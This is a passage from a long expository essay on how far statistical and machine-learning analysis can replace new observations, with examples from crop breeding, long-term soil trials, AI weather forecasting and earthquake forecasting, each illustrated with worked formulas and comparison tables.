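That is still a high accuracy, so a breeder who could plant at enough sites would learn most of what there is to know about average yield in a single season. Breeders may learn even more from one season of rice. In the Bangladeshi trials analysed in *50 years of rice breeding in Bangladesh*, the interaction between variety and year was 6% to 16% as large as the genetic variance, compared with 27% for the maize. But the maize estimate rests on only eight seasons. The formula also treats sites as independent, although neighbouring fields share weather. And a single season may not include the drought or disease outbreak that would ruin a variety.

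Drones and field robots mainly reduce the plot term. They can measure plant height and leaf cover on thousands of plots, several times a season. *Enhancing yield prediction from plot-level satellite imagery through genotype and environment* estimates maize yields from satellite images of single plots. If such measurements removed all the plot noise from the ten-site, one-year trial, V would fall from 3.5 to 2.2. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the noise comes from patchy soil.

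### The breeder's equation

Breeders also have to create better varieties, by crossing the best plants and selecting among their descendants. Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, treat the *breeder's equation* as the foundation for this work:

gain per year = i × r × σ / L.

Selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents are above the average candidate, in standard deviations. Accuracy, r, is the correlation in the table above. The genetic spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the candidates' true genetic values, and L is the length of a breeding cycle in years.

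*Genomic prediction* trades accuracy for speed. Breeders fit a statistical model to plants whose DNA and yields they know, then use it to score new seedlings from DNA alone. Suppose a breeder keeps the best tenth of the candidates, which makes i about 1.75, and the genetic spread is 0.5 tonnes per hectare. With field trials that have an accuracy of 0.8 and a five-year cycle, the gain is

1.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.14 tonnes per hectare per year.

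If genomic prediction has an accuracy of only 0.5 but shortens the cycle to two years, the gain is

1.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 ≈ 0.22 tonnes per hectare per year.

The less accurate method is more than 50% faster, and it would remain faster as long as its accuracy exceeded 0.32. These inputs are illustrative, but an accuracy of 0.5 is realistic. *SPDC‐HG* reports accuracies of 0.47 to 0.80 for nine maize traits. Prediction can also raise selection intensity. In the same paper, the model scored all 35,245 possible crosses between 266 parent lines, far more than breeders could plant.

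The seed company Corteva ran one of the largest field tests of genomic prediction. Science Societies' *The Big BIT maize experiment* (2025) describes 7,662 hybrids (crosses between inbred lines) grown at 23 locations over three years, and reports "remarkably high" correlations between predicted scores and field performance. Outsiders may find this hard to verify because the original paper called the data confidential, according to *Correction to “The Big BIT maize experiment”* (2026).

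Breeders who use genomic prediction still need field trials. The model becomes less accurate as new generations become less like the plants used to fit it, so breeders have to keep growing and measuring new plants to update it.

Actual progress in breeding has been slow. In the German wheat trials, better genetics raised yields by about 56 kilograms per hectare a year between 1983 and 2014, or 0.65% of the 1983 level. The grain's protein content fell by 8% over the same period, also mainly for genetic reasons. *In pursuit of a better world* warns that such trade-offs between traits are common, so a faster breeding cycle can also speed up unwanted changes.

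### Six generations a year

After crossing two wheat plants, breeders need several generations of self-fertilisation before the descendants breed true. Each generation halves the share of genes for which a plant carries two different versions. Most of this work doesn't require measuring yield, so breeders can do it indoors. In *speed breeding*, lamps typically stay on for 22 hours a day to make the plants flower sooner, and breeders harvest the seed early.

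*Faster, Smarter, Precise* reports four to seven generations a year for cereals such as wheat and for cool-season legumes, compared with one in the field. Soybean normally needs short days to flower, but *Rapid generation advancement in soybean* reports six generations a year with a method that gives the plants 22 hours of light only after they flower.

Speed breeding speeds up the whole breeding programme much less than it speeds up the early generations. *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* models a cycle of eight generations, one per year. Speed breeding compresses the first four into a single year, so the cycle takes five years instead of eight and runs 1.6 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, it can't run more than twice as fast unless breeders also shorten the last four years.

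Testing and approval take up much of the remaining time. *Research and developmental strategies to hasten the improvement of orphan crops* allows three to seven years for breeding, about four for tests of yield, disease resistance and quality, and one to three for release, or 8 to 14 years in total. If breeding took only one year, the total would still be six to eight years.

Breeders can also send seed to a winter nursery in the other hemisphere, which allows two or three generations a year without special lamps. The nursery provides an extra season of real weather, but its day length, soils and diseases may differ from those at home, so a variety's yield there is a poor substitute for its yield in another season at home.

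In a growth room, researchers can create a heatwave on demand instead of waiting years for one, but growth rooms leave out much of what happens in a field, including strong wind. In Potze and colleagues' model, wind speed was one of the most important environmental influences on maize yield. Strong wind can knock plants over, and in 18% of the plots used to train the model, more than a tenth of the plants had broken or fallen.

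### Predicting a season from a computer

Breeders might be able to plant fewer new varieties if a model could predict their yields in a new season. *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition* (Washburn, Varela and colleagues, 2024) describes an open competition that Genomes to Fields held to test such predictions. Teams received maize yields from 217 environments (an environment is one site in one year) between 2014 and 2021. They had to predict the 2022 yields of 548 hybrids in 26 environments, without seeing any of that year's yields. The project had previously tested only 8% of those hybrids.

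Thirty of the 128 registered teams submitted predictions. The winners, a group from Corteva, had a typical error of 2.33 tonnes per hectare, about 23% of the average yield. The correlation between their predicted and actual yields was 0.63 across all environments, but averaged only 0.36 within a single environment. The higher figure mostly reflects success in telling good environments from bad ones, while a breeder needs to know which hybrid will do best in a given field. The second-place team used no genetic data, although some genetic information probably reached its model indirectly, because the project tends to plant hybrids where they are adapted.

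The test was easy in one respect, because the organisers gave the teams the 2022 weather records and earlier trials had used every site. A breeder predicting yields before planting would know much less. The models still had trouble with the highest- and lowest-yielding environments, and their predictions clustered too closely around the average. Some of the error was unavoidable because the measured yields were noisy.

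Newer models have improved on these results only modestly. Potze and colleagues trained separate neural networks for genes, environment and interactions. Their error across all environments was 2.40 tonnes per hectare, compared with 2.46 for the competition winner, and the correlation within environments was 0.38. *LSTM-attention-guided graph neural networks for integrated genotype–Environment modeling in maize yield prediction* reports a larger improvement, to 2.21 tonnes. That test was easier, because the 2022 yields were already public and the figure is for the best of three designs compared on those yields.

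Potze and colleagues also tested how well their model predicted interactions. In environments from its training data, it did as well for new hybrids as for familiar ones, but its accuracy dropped sharply in new environments. For new hybrids in new environments, the correlation was 0.07, while even a perfect model would reach only about 0.51 because of plot noise. The training data covered more than 120,000 plots but only 212 environments and eight years of weather. The number of environments and years matters more than the number of plots for learning how weather affects a crop.

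Researchers can add more environments only by running trials for more seasons. *Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype by environment prediction competition* (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's next competition, which had training data from 272 environments after two more years of trials. Earlier field tests of a hybrid also improve predictions a great deal. In 2022, the predictions of Potze and colleagues' model had a within-environment correlation of 0.59 for hybrids the project had already grown and 0.34 for new ones.

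Crop simulation is another way to compensate for the shortage of seasons. Programs such as APSIM calculate a plant's growth from weather, soil and management, so a researcher can run one variety through 50 years of recorded weather in minutes. But if the program underestimates how badly drought harms that variety, the same error will appear in every simulated drought. The competition's organisers gave the teams data calculated with APSIM, and the teams' predictions still had large errors. For now, simulation and genomic prediction are more useful for eliminating weak candidates and choosing trial sites than for replacing the final years of testing.

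### Broadbalk since 1843

Some questions about soil take longer to answer than any breeding programme lasts. Researchers at Rothamsted in England have grown wheat on all or part of a field called Broadbalk every year since 1843, according to *The landscape model*. Different strips receive different fertilisers or manure.

The treatments have had large effects on the soil. *Edaphic factors and plants influence denitrification in soils from a long-term arable* gives the soil's carbon content as 0.93% in a strip without nitrogen fertiliser and 3.21% in one that receives 35 tonnes of manure per hectare each year. It is 6.23% in a corner of the field that Rothamsted stopped farming in 1882 and that is now woodland.

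Smaller effects take decades to detect. *Is it possible to attain the same soil organic matter content in* reports 38 tonnes of carbon per hectare in a strip with a typical amount of nitrogen fertiliser and 31 tonnes in an unfertilised one. The 7-tonne difference built up over more than 160 years, so it averages about 40 kilograms a year, or roughly 0.1% of the carbon in the soil. The change was probably faster at first, but a researcher comparing the strips after three years could easily have missed it among the ordinary differences between soil samples.

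Rothamsted also stores old soil samples, so researchers can measure things that nobody thought of measuring at the time. *Sulfur's Long Game* uses samples from 1865 to 2010 to study how the chemical forms of sulphur in the soil changed. Air pollution added about 65 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year at its peak in the 1970s but only about 5 by the 2000s, and no new experiment could recreate that history.

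The experiment's founders laid out the strips before modern statistics and did not repeat each treatment on randomly chosen strips. Some differences between strips may therefore come from the original soil, and running the experiment for more years cannot fix this.

Analysis can sometimes replace part of the wait. *The importance of long‐term experiments in agriculture* describes a method called curve shifting, which Rothamsted's researchers used at Saxmundham, another experimental site. They stopped adding phosphorus to eight plots with different starting amounts and measured the decline for 14 years. A plot that starts with less phosphorus resembles a later stage of one that starts with more. The researchers slid the eight curves along the time axis until they overlapped to get a single curve covering much more than 14 years.

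Curve shifting assumes that the rate of decline depends only on how much phosphorus is left, not on how the soil reached that level. Computer models of soil carbon also depend on assumptions about slow processes, and *Consolidating soil carbon turnover models by improved estimates of belowground carbon input* calls long-term field experiments the best foundation for calibrating them. Such a model can estimate within minutes how a new farming method will affect the soil by 2100. If the method creates conditions that no long-term experiment has recorded, researchers will need many more harvests to check the estimate.

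## What machine-learning weather forecasts owe to observations

Better analysis has achieved more in weather forecasting than in perhaps any other observational science. Since 2022, neural networks trained on existing records have overtaken physics-based forecasts on most standard measures, without needing new satellites or weather stations. But those records took decades to collect, and almost every forecast still starts from measurements made in the last few hours.

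### Estimating the current weather

A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches, say, ten days ahead. The program needs a starting value for every box, but instruments cover only some places, at irregular times, and many don't measure the required quantities directly. A satellite, for example, records microwaves from the air rather than the air's temperature.

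Forecasters fill the gaps by *data assimilation*, which combines new observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 20 °C for a town, with a typical error σ_f of 1 °C, and a thermometer there reads 22 °C, with a typical error σ_o of 0.5 °C. If the errors are independent, the best estimate is

estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²).

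Here K is 0.8 and the estimate is 21.6 °C. Its typical error is about 0.45 °C, smaller than the error of either the forecast or the thermometer alone.

ECMWF does this for the whole atmosphere at once, with a method called 4D-Var. It searches for the starting state x that minimises

J(x) = Σ (x − earlier forecast)² / σ_f² + Σ (simulated reading − actual reading)² / σ_o².

This form is simplified, and the full version also allows for correlated errors. To get the simulated readings, the program runs the weather model forward from x and calculates what each instrument should have recorded when it took its reading. The earlier forecast also carries information from place to place, so a balloon launched in Japan today improves tomorrow's estimate for the Pacific, where few balloons fly.

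The ERA5 reanalysis applies the same procedure to old observations and gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940, on a grid of about 31 kilometres. Its values therefore combine measurements with the physics in the model, and come mostly from the model where there were few instruments.

### Learning from the archive

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned to forecast from ERA5. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) describes a smaller version with 36.7 million weights (adjustable numbers), trained on data from 1979 to 2015. The network receives two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, including temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels. The training program compares the prediction with ERA5, averages the squared errors and changes every weight slightly to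 reduce the average. It repeats this many times over the 37 years, which contain about 54,000 six-hour steps. To forecast ten days ahead, the trained network runs 40 times, feeding each prediction into the next run.

Training a network on squared error pushes its predictions towards the average of the possible outcomes. If the air over a city is equally likely to reach 38 °C or 42 °C, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 40 °C, which matches neither outcome. Forecasts from such a network therefore become smoother further into the future, as the possible outcomes differ more.

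Newer systems avoid this by producing an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that together show the range of possible weather. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a plausible next state, so different noise produces a different forecast. Other systems, such as Google's WeatherNext 2, learn by minimising the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For an ensemble, this is

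CRPS = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of forecasts.

The second term rewards variety among the forecasts, so the network can't improve its score by making them all equal to the average. For a single forecast, the score is the size of the error.

### How much better the forecasts are

*GraphCast* (2022) reports that its network beat the most accurate physics-based single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 test measures and produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, say that trained networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics-based models. This comparison excludes the computing needed to train the networks and make the reanalysis.

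ECMWF now runs its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), beside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The single-forecast version became operational in February 2025 (Chantry, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*), and an ensemble of 51 forecasts followed in July. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS outperforms IFS for most variables, with errors 5% to 15% lower in the medium range, roughly three days to two weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports improvements of up to 25% for the ensemble, but worse temperature forecasts high in the atmosphere.

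ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026. It says the new AIFS also forecasts ocean waves and snow cover better than the new IFS. The upgrade made forecasts of rising and sinking air in the tropics more realistic. ECMWF found that this did not directly improve the forecast scores, so a network can apparently score well while getting part of the circulation wrong.

Simple statistics can recover some of the same gain. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. They included a version of the IFS ensemble that they had corrected for systematic errors, as weather services usually do before issuing a forecast.

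| Forecast, three days ahead | CRPS compared with uncorrected IFS | Compared with corrected IFS (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% lower | 13% lower |
| WeatherGen (based on GenCast) | 17% lower | 3% lower |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% lower | – |

More than half of WeatherNext 2's advantage was therefore available from a much simpler method.

### Taking observations away

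All the forecasts in that comparison, including the networks', started from ECMWF's conventional data assimilation. Forecasters measure the value of the observations that go into it with *data-denial experiments*, in which they rerun past forecasts without one kind of data. When ECMWF left out all aircraft reports in a 2019 test, errors in short-range forecasts rose by up to 15% for wind and temperature at cruising height, and by up to 3% for surface pressure. Satellite data can matter more to the forecast of a single storm. Without data from polar-orbiting satellites, ECMWF's forecasts four to five days before Hurricane Sandy reached New Jersey in 2012 would have shown the storm staying at sea.

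*Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) cites a more extreme experiment from 2019, in which a modern physics-based model received only surface pressure readings. Its estimate of the current weather was about as good as an ordinary forecast made three to four days earlier. By this measure, the rest of the observing system adds three to four days of warning. The result also shows how much a good model can reconstruct from a few observations.

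Real losses of observations are harder to assess than experimental ones. In 2020 the pandemic grounded most flights and the number of aircraft reports fell by more than half, but the effect on forecasts was hard to separate from normal variation, because some months are easier to predict than others. In 2025 staff shortages led the US National Weather Service to stop or reduce balloon launches at about a dozen of its roughly 100 stations. That summer the US government announced that it would stop distributing microwave data from ageing military satellites, then postponed the cutoff to September 2026. A dozen stations are a small part of the global network, so the cuts to launches probably do little damage to average forecast scores. The damage could be larger for a storm that passes over a region where launches have stopped.

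Data denial is harder to interpret for a machine-learned system, because the result depends on what the network has learned to use as well as on what the instruments can contribute. FuXiWeather2, a Chinese forecasting system, uses a neural network for assimilation as well as forecasting. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) reports odd results from removing radio occultation and two microwave instruments. The researchers suspected that the network had never learned to use these data properly, because they were often missing from the training records. After the researchers filled the gaps with simulated data, the same instruments appeared too important, because the simulated readings lacked realistic errors.

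### Forecasting straight from observations

Some newer systems do without conventional assimilation. Aardvark Weather, developed at the University of Cambridge with several partners, uses raw readings from satellites, balloons, ships and weather stations to produce a global forecast on a desktop computer. It takes in only a small fraction of the observations that weather agencies use, yet on many measures it matched or beat the US weather service's main physics-based model, which is generally less accurate than ECMWF's. Its training data included ERA5, which was made with a physics-based model, so Aardvark does without such a model only when making a forecast.

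ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP trains only on observations. It learns, for instance, which microwave readings tend to precede which thermometer readings, and it can make useful forecasts up to five days ahead. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes ObsCast, which takes a similar approach for single regions and produces hourly maps. ObsCast does not yet model the atmosphere in three dimensions. In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues wrote that most AI weather models still relied on conventional assimilation for their starting conditions.

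These systems would make forecasting much cheaper for countries that cannot afford to develop a physics-based model, but they depend even more on measurement. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that a system built only on observations would be vulnerable to interruptions, upgrades and calibration changes in the observing network. A physics-based model can still use the laws of motion when a satellite fails.

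### The two-week limit

Even with excellent observations, forecasts fail eventually because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow. If an error e₀ doubles every τ days, it reaches the size E at which the forecast is useless after

t = τ × log₂(E / e₀) days.

Halving the starting error therefore extends useful forecasts by only τ days, however large that error was. If τ is two days, then by the square-root rule, extending them by two days would take four times as many independent observations.

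This formula still allows forecasts of any length, given good enough observations. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the real limit is stricter, because errors grow faster in small features such as thunderclouds than in large ones such as storm systems. In the standard version of the argument, halving the size of the smallest feature that forecasters can observe adds only about 63% as much time as the previous halving did. If the first step is worth five days, then even infinitely many steps are worth only

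5 + 3.2 + 2.0 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a finite limit can arise however dense the network becomes.

The well-known two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. They also list later estimates. According to one, cutting the errors in today's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In very detailed models, simulations started from two almost identical states stayed more alike than two random weather states for 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

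### Adjusting the start of a forecast

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit in a new way, using GraphCast. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can work backwards through it to calculate how each starting value affects the error days later. For every midnight and noon (UTC) of 2020, a total of 732 start times, they ran a two-day forecast from ERA5 and compared it with ERA5 data for those two days. They changed the starting state slightly to reduce the error, repeated this up to 100 times, and extended the forecast by three days at a time until it covered two weeks. For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and continued to 32 days.

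The adjusted starting states reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%, so typical errors were about 63% smaller. The squared error fell by at least 77% for every start time. In the longer runs, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for more than 30 days, and that errors in small features may have only a weak effect on large ones.

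Forecasters cannot use this procedure in real time, because improving a forecast made on 1 March requires knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim accept this, and claim only that there are starting states that produce better forecasts. Forecasters also cannot reuse old corrections, because most of them are specific to one day's weather. Adding the average of all 732 corrections to each starting state reduced the error by only 1% to 2%.

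The adjusted starting state may also be less accurate than ERA5, if its errors cancel GraphCast's mistakes. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a Huawei network with a different design. The squared error of its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data. Other evidence supports the adjustments. They were about as large as the errors that forecasters expect in such data, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which balloon measurements suggest is too weak in ERA5.

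The same researchers, Vonich and Hakim, have since strengthened the objection. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted GraphCast separately for each of 36 start times in 2017 and kept the starting state fixed.

| What they adjusted | Adjustable numbers | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10.8 million | 79% |
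| Model, one correction per forecast | 0.18 million | 76% |
| Both | 11 million | 80% |
| Model, a new correction each day | 1.8 million | 87% |

Changing the model reduced forecast error almost as much as changing the initial conditions. Even a model correction with only 1,536 adjustable parameters reduced the error at day ten by 71%. The improvement therefore cannot show whether the original error came from the model or the initial conditions.

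Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This raised Pangu-Weather's gain from 14% to 21%, but the gain GraphCast got from changing only the starting state fell from 79% to 31%. Much of the original improvement was apparently specific to GraphCast. They now say that possible overfitting "raises uncertainty" about their earlier interpretation. The two-week limit is therefore in more doubt than before 2025, but nobody has made a real forecast that exceeds it.

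### Weather missing from the archive

A network trained on past weather might fail to forecast weather unlike any in its training data. Sun and colleagues tested this by training two versions of a network called FourCastNet, each with a quarter of the training archive removed. For the first, they removed every state that contained a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or stronger. For the second, they removed states at random from those without such storms. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones.

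The version trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as one trained on all of it. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather equally well, but it could not predict a Category 5 storm. When it started from a storm that was already strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Strong winter storms elsewhere in the archive did not help, because they work differently. But when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the Atlantic or only from the western Pacific, the network still predicted some intense storms in that ocean, having learned from those in the other.

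Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts on real record-breaking weather instead of altering the archive. They looked for places where the weather in 2018 or 2020 broke the local record for that month since 1979. For 2020, they found 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. ECMWF's single physics-based forecast beat GraphCast and two other neural networks on these cases at almost every lead time. The networks' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

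Some of this follows from how those networks learned. If a city has an even chance of 38 °C or 42 °C and the record is 41 °C, a network that predicts the average will forecast 40 °C and miss any new record. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing ensembles. Two other groups have already tested them, with a different result. Wessel and colleagues found that 39% to 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The corrected IFS ensemble missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2, but its forecasts of records were less accurate overall.

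In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles with a score that counts both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles were 18% to 34% better than IFS for record heat and 34% to 41% better for record cold. For wind, three were better and one was much worse. Nearly all of WeatherNext 2's advantage on record heat came from cases in which no record fell. When records fell, its forecasts were about 3% worse than those of IFS. The test included only 28 cases of the most extreme heat, some probably from the same heatwave.

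The results also depended on which estimate of the real weather the researchers checked the forecasts against. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with ECMWF's operational estimate, three of the four AI ensembles went from beating IFS on ordinary temperature two days ahead to scoring 43% to 61% worse. Those three had been trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it. WeatherNext 2, which Google had fine-tuned on the operational estimate, stayed ahead. Uncertainty about what the weather was can therefore be as large as the difference between forecasting systems. Checking forecasts against independent thermometers helps, and Wessel and colleagues report that station readings confirmed their results.

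### Dividing the credit

In one sense, the recent gain is due entirely to analysis, because the networks and the physics-based models start from the same observations, and the archive existed before anyone trained a network on it. The gain in forecasting time is moderate, though the saving in computation is far larger. If errors double every two days, reducing them by 5% to 15% adds about 4 to 11 hours. Forecasts have improved by roughly a day per decade since the 1980s, so this equals one and a half to five years of normal progress.

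Analysis has produced gains like this before. Hersbach and colleagues found that forecasts started from ERA5 stay accurate for up to a day longer than those started from its predecessor, which covers much of the same period but was made with older software. ERA5 also uses more observations, so better software explains only part of the improvement.

The archive's share of the credit can't be expressed as a percentage, because GraphCast could not exist without ERA5 or make a forecast without current observations. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, removing a random quarter of the archive barely affected the network's forecasts, so more data on ordinary weather would probably add little. Removing the strongest cyclones, however, left the network unable to predict them. The next gains from measurement are therefore likely to come from observing rare events and regions with few instruments.

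Weather forecasting also had advantages that few other fields share. Its archive covers the whole globe, many times a day, over decades, and the same kinds of storm recur in different places. Physicists already knew the laws of motion well enough to turn scattered readings into a complete record. Forecasters can also check every prediction within days, so they find out whether a new method works.

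## Whether better analysis can forecast earthquakes

Seismologists lack most of the advantages that weather forecasters had. They cannot measure the forces on a fault at the depth where large earthquakes start, and they may wait centuries for the same fault to break again. But they have decades of recordings, and software now finds far more in them than the original analysts did. Earthquake forecasting is therefore a test of how much analysis can achieve when some of the most important measurements are missing.

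An earthquake *prediction* has to give the time, place and magnitude in advance. Owen (2023) reports in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* that nobody has a way to do this. A *forecast* gives probabilities, such as a 5% chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in a region within a week. *Early warning*, such as Google's phone alerts, begins after the fault has started to break and gives people seconds to take cover.

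### The standard forecast

Most short-term forecasts come from the *epidemic-type aftershock sequence* (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake can trigger others, and those can trigger more. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted it, according to Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*. In the form that *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) uses as a baseline, the expected number of earthquakes per day at time t is

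λ(t) = μ + Σ k × e^(a × (mᵢ − m₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p.

μ is the background rate, which covers earthquakes that no earlier one triggered. The sum runs over every earlier earthquake i, with magnitude mᵢ and time tᵢ, and m₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue. The exponential term gives larger earthquakes more aftershocks. The parameter a sets how many more, and k sets the overall level. Dividing by (t − tᵢ + c)^p makes the aftershock rate fall over time, roughly as 1/time when p is close to 1, and the small constant c keeps the rate finite at the start. Magnitudes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, so the number of earthquakes falls tenfold for each unit increase in magnitude. The full model also spreads aftershocks over a map, usually with their density falling equally in every direction.

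Suppose a magnitude 7 earthquake has just happened. Take m₀ = 3, k = 0.01, p = 1, c = 0.05 days and a = 2.3, which means ten times as many aftershocks for each unit of magnitude. The earthquake then directly triggers 100 / (t + 0.05) aftershocks a day of magnitude 3 or more. Over the first week this adds up to

100 × ln(7.05 / 0.05) ≈ 495.

About one in 1,000 of these will reach magnitude 6, so the expected number is 0.495. The probability of at least one is

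1 − e^(−0.495) ≈ 39%.

| Period | Expected aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more | Chance of magnitude 5 or more | Magnitude 6 or more | Magnitude 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 495 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| Second week | 69 | 50% | 7% | 0.7% |

The settings are illustrative, and the full model would add the aftershocks of aftershocks. In a region that has a magnitude 7 earthquake every 150 years on average, the chance of one in an ordinary week is about 0.013%. The first earthquake therefore makes another of that size nearly 400 times as likely, though still unlikely. This helps rescue teams decide whether to enter damaged buildings, but the model is of little use before the first earthquake. Zhong (2025), in *Earthquake Forecasting with ETAS.inlabru*, found that the model needs at least one main earthquake and its aftershocks in the data to forecast reliably.

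### Hidden earthquakes in old recordings

A traditional detector compares the strength of the last few seconds of a recording with the average over a longer period, and reports an earthquake when the ratio is high enough. It misses small earthquakes whose signals barely rise above the noise. *Template matching* finds many of these by searching archived recordings for close matches to the waveform of a known earthquake. This works because two earthquakes in nearly the same place produce similar waveforms, even if one is much weaker.

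Ross, Trugman and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for hidden earthquakes in Southern California*, applied template matching to the regional network's entire archive for 2008 to 2017. They found 1.81 million earthquakes, up from about 180,000. Hydro International's *Scientists Identify Almost 2 Million Previously 'Hidden' Earthquakes* (2019) puts the average at 495 a day, or about one every three minutes. According to SCEDC's *The QTM Seismicity Catalog*, the team limited false detections by accepting a match only if it exceeded 9.5 times the typical fluctuation.

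Seismologists had previously taken about twenty years to achieve a similar gain. *Detecting millions of earthquakes in southern California with template matching* (Ross, Hauksson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the magnitude above which the region's catalogue is complete had fallen from about 2.5 to 1.5 over that time. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, that drop also means the catalogue includes about ten times as many earthquakes.

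Template matching finds only earthquakes that resemble a known one. Neural networks avoid this restriction because they learn to distinguish earthquakes from noise using millions of labelled recordings. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) reports that they now identify arriving waves about as reliably as a human analyst and produce catalogues with up to ten times as many earthquakes. The new catalogues show the shapes of faults in much more detail. Caltech's *Scientists Identify Almost 2 Million Previously Hidden Earthquakes* says that the Californian catalogue contains previously undetected foreshocks of larger earthquakes.

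### Whether richer catalogues help

Feeding catalogues with more small earthquakes to established forecasting models has so far brought only limited gains, according to Zhu. The extra earthquakes ought to improve forecasts, since the ETAS model lets each of them trigger others. Mancini, Segou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Use of High-Resolution and Deep-Learning Seismic Catalogs*, tested this on the earthquakes that struck central Italy in 2016 and 2017. They used three enhanced catalogues that were complete to at least two magnitude units below the real-time catalogue, which implies about 100 times as many earthquakes.

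Mancini and colleagues looked for the reasons. Forecasters typically divide the map into squares at least 2 kilometres across, which are too coarse to show small earthquakes triggering others nearby. Catalogues also list different magnitudes and positions for the same earthquakes, and even small differences can change a forecast's score. The forecasting method may therefore have lost some of the information in the richer catalogues.

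Earthquake catalogues are also least complete when forecasters most need them. In the hours after a large earthquake, long-lasting vibrations from it and its biggest aftershocks mask the smaller aftershocks. Better detection software can recover some of these, but not those recorded too faintly to separate from the other vibrations.

### Neural networks against ETAS

If the forecasting method is the obstacle, a more flexible method might do better. Two early neural models that forecast only the timing of earthquakes improved moderately on a version of ETAS that also forecast only timing. One of them, described in *Forecasting the 2016-2017 Central Apennines Earthquake Sequence*, used high-resolution data from central Italy.

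Later models added location, but their developers tested them poorly. The usual test used Japanese earthquakes from 1990 to 2020 and left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier. That period includes the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan. The test also alternated training and test periods, so a model could learn from aftershocks that came just after the period it had to forecast.

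Stockman and colleagues built EarthquakeNPP to replace this test. It contains Californian catalogues from 1971 to 2021, including parts of the template-matching catalogue, and always tests models on years after those used for training. They compared five neural models with ETAS. For three of them, the score was the average logarithm of the probability density the model had assigned to the earthquakes that occurred. A lead of 0.7 means that a model gave those earthquakes about twice the density its rival did. ETAS scored best on location in every catalogue. The neural models came close to ETAS on timing and occasionally did slightly better.

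The researchers gave the other two models, SMASH and DSTPP, a test closer to what agencies do. For each day of the test period, they used each model to simulate the next 24 hours 10,000 times and checked whether the real earthquakes fell within the range of the simulations. A perfect model would pass on about 95% of days.

| Catalogue | Number of earthquakes: ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP | Locations: ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
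|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All California | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 92.0% | 68.6% | 88.6% |
| Southern California | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% | 88.3% | 51.1% | 6.1% |
| San Jacinto fault, template matching | 95.4% | 81.7% | 85.7% | 91.7% | 55.6% | 85.7% |
| Salton Sea, template matching | 93.6% | 75.8% | 87.7% | 90.9% | 53.6% | 88.8% |
| San Jacinto fault, dense network | 88.3% | 69.3% | 0.5% | 86.6% | 84.5% | 30.9% |

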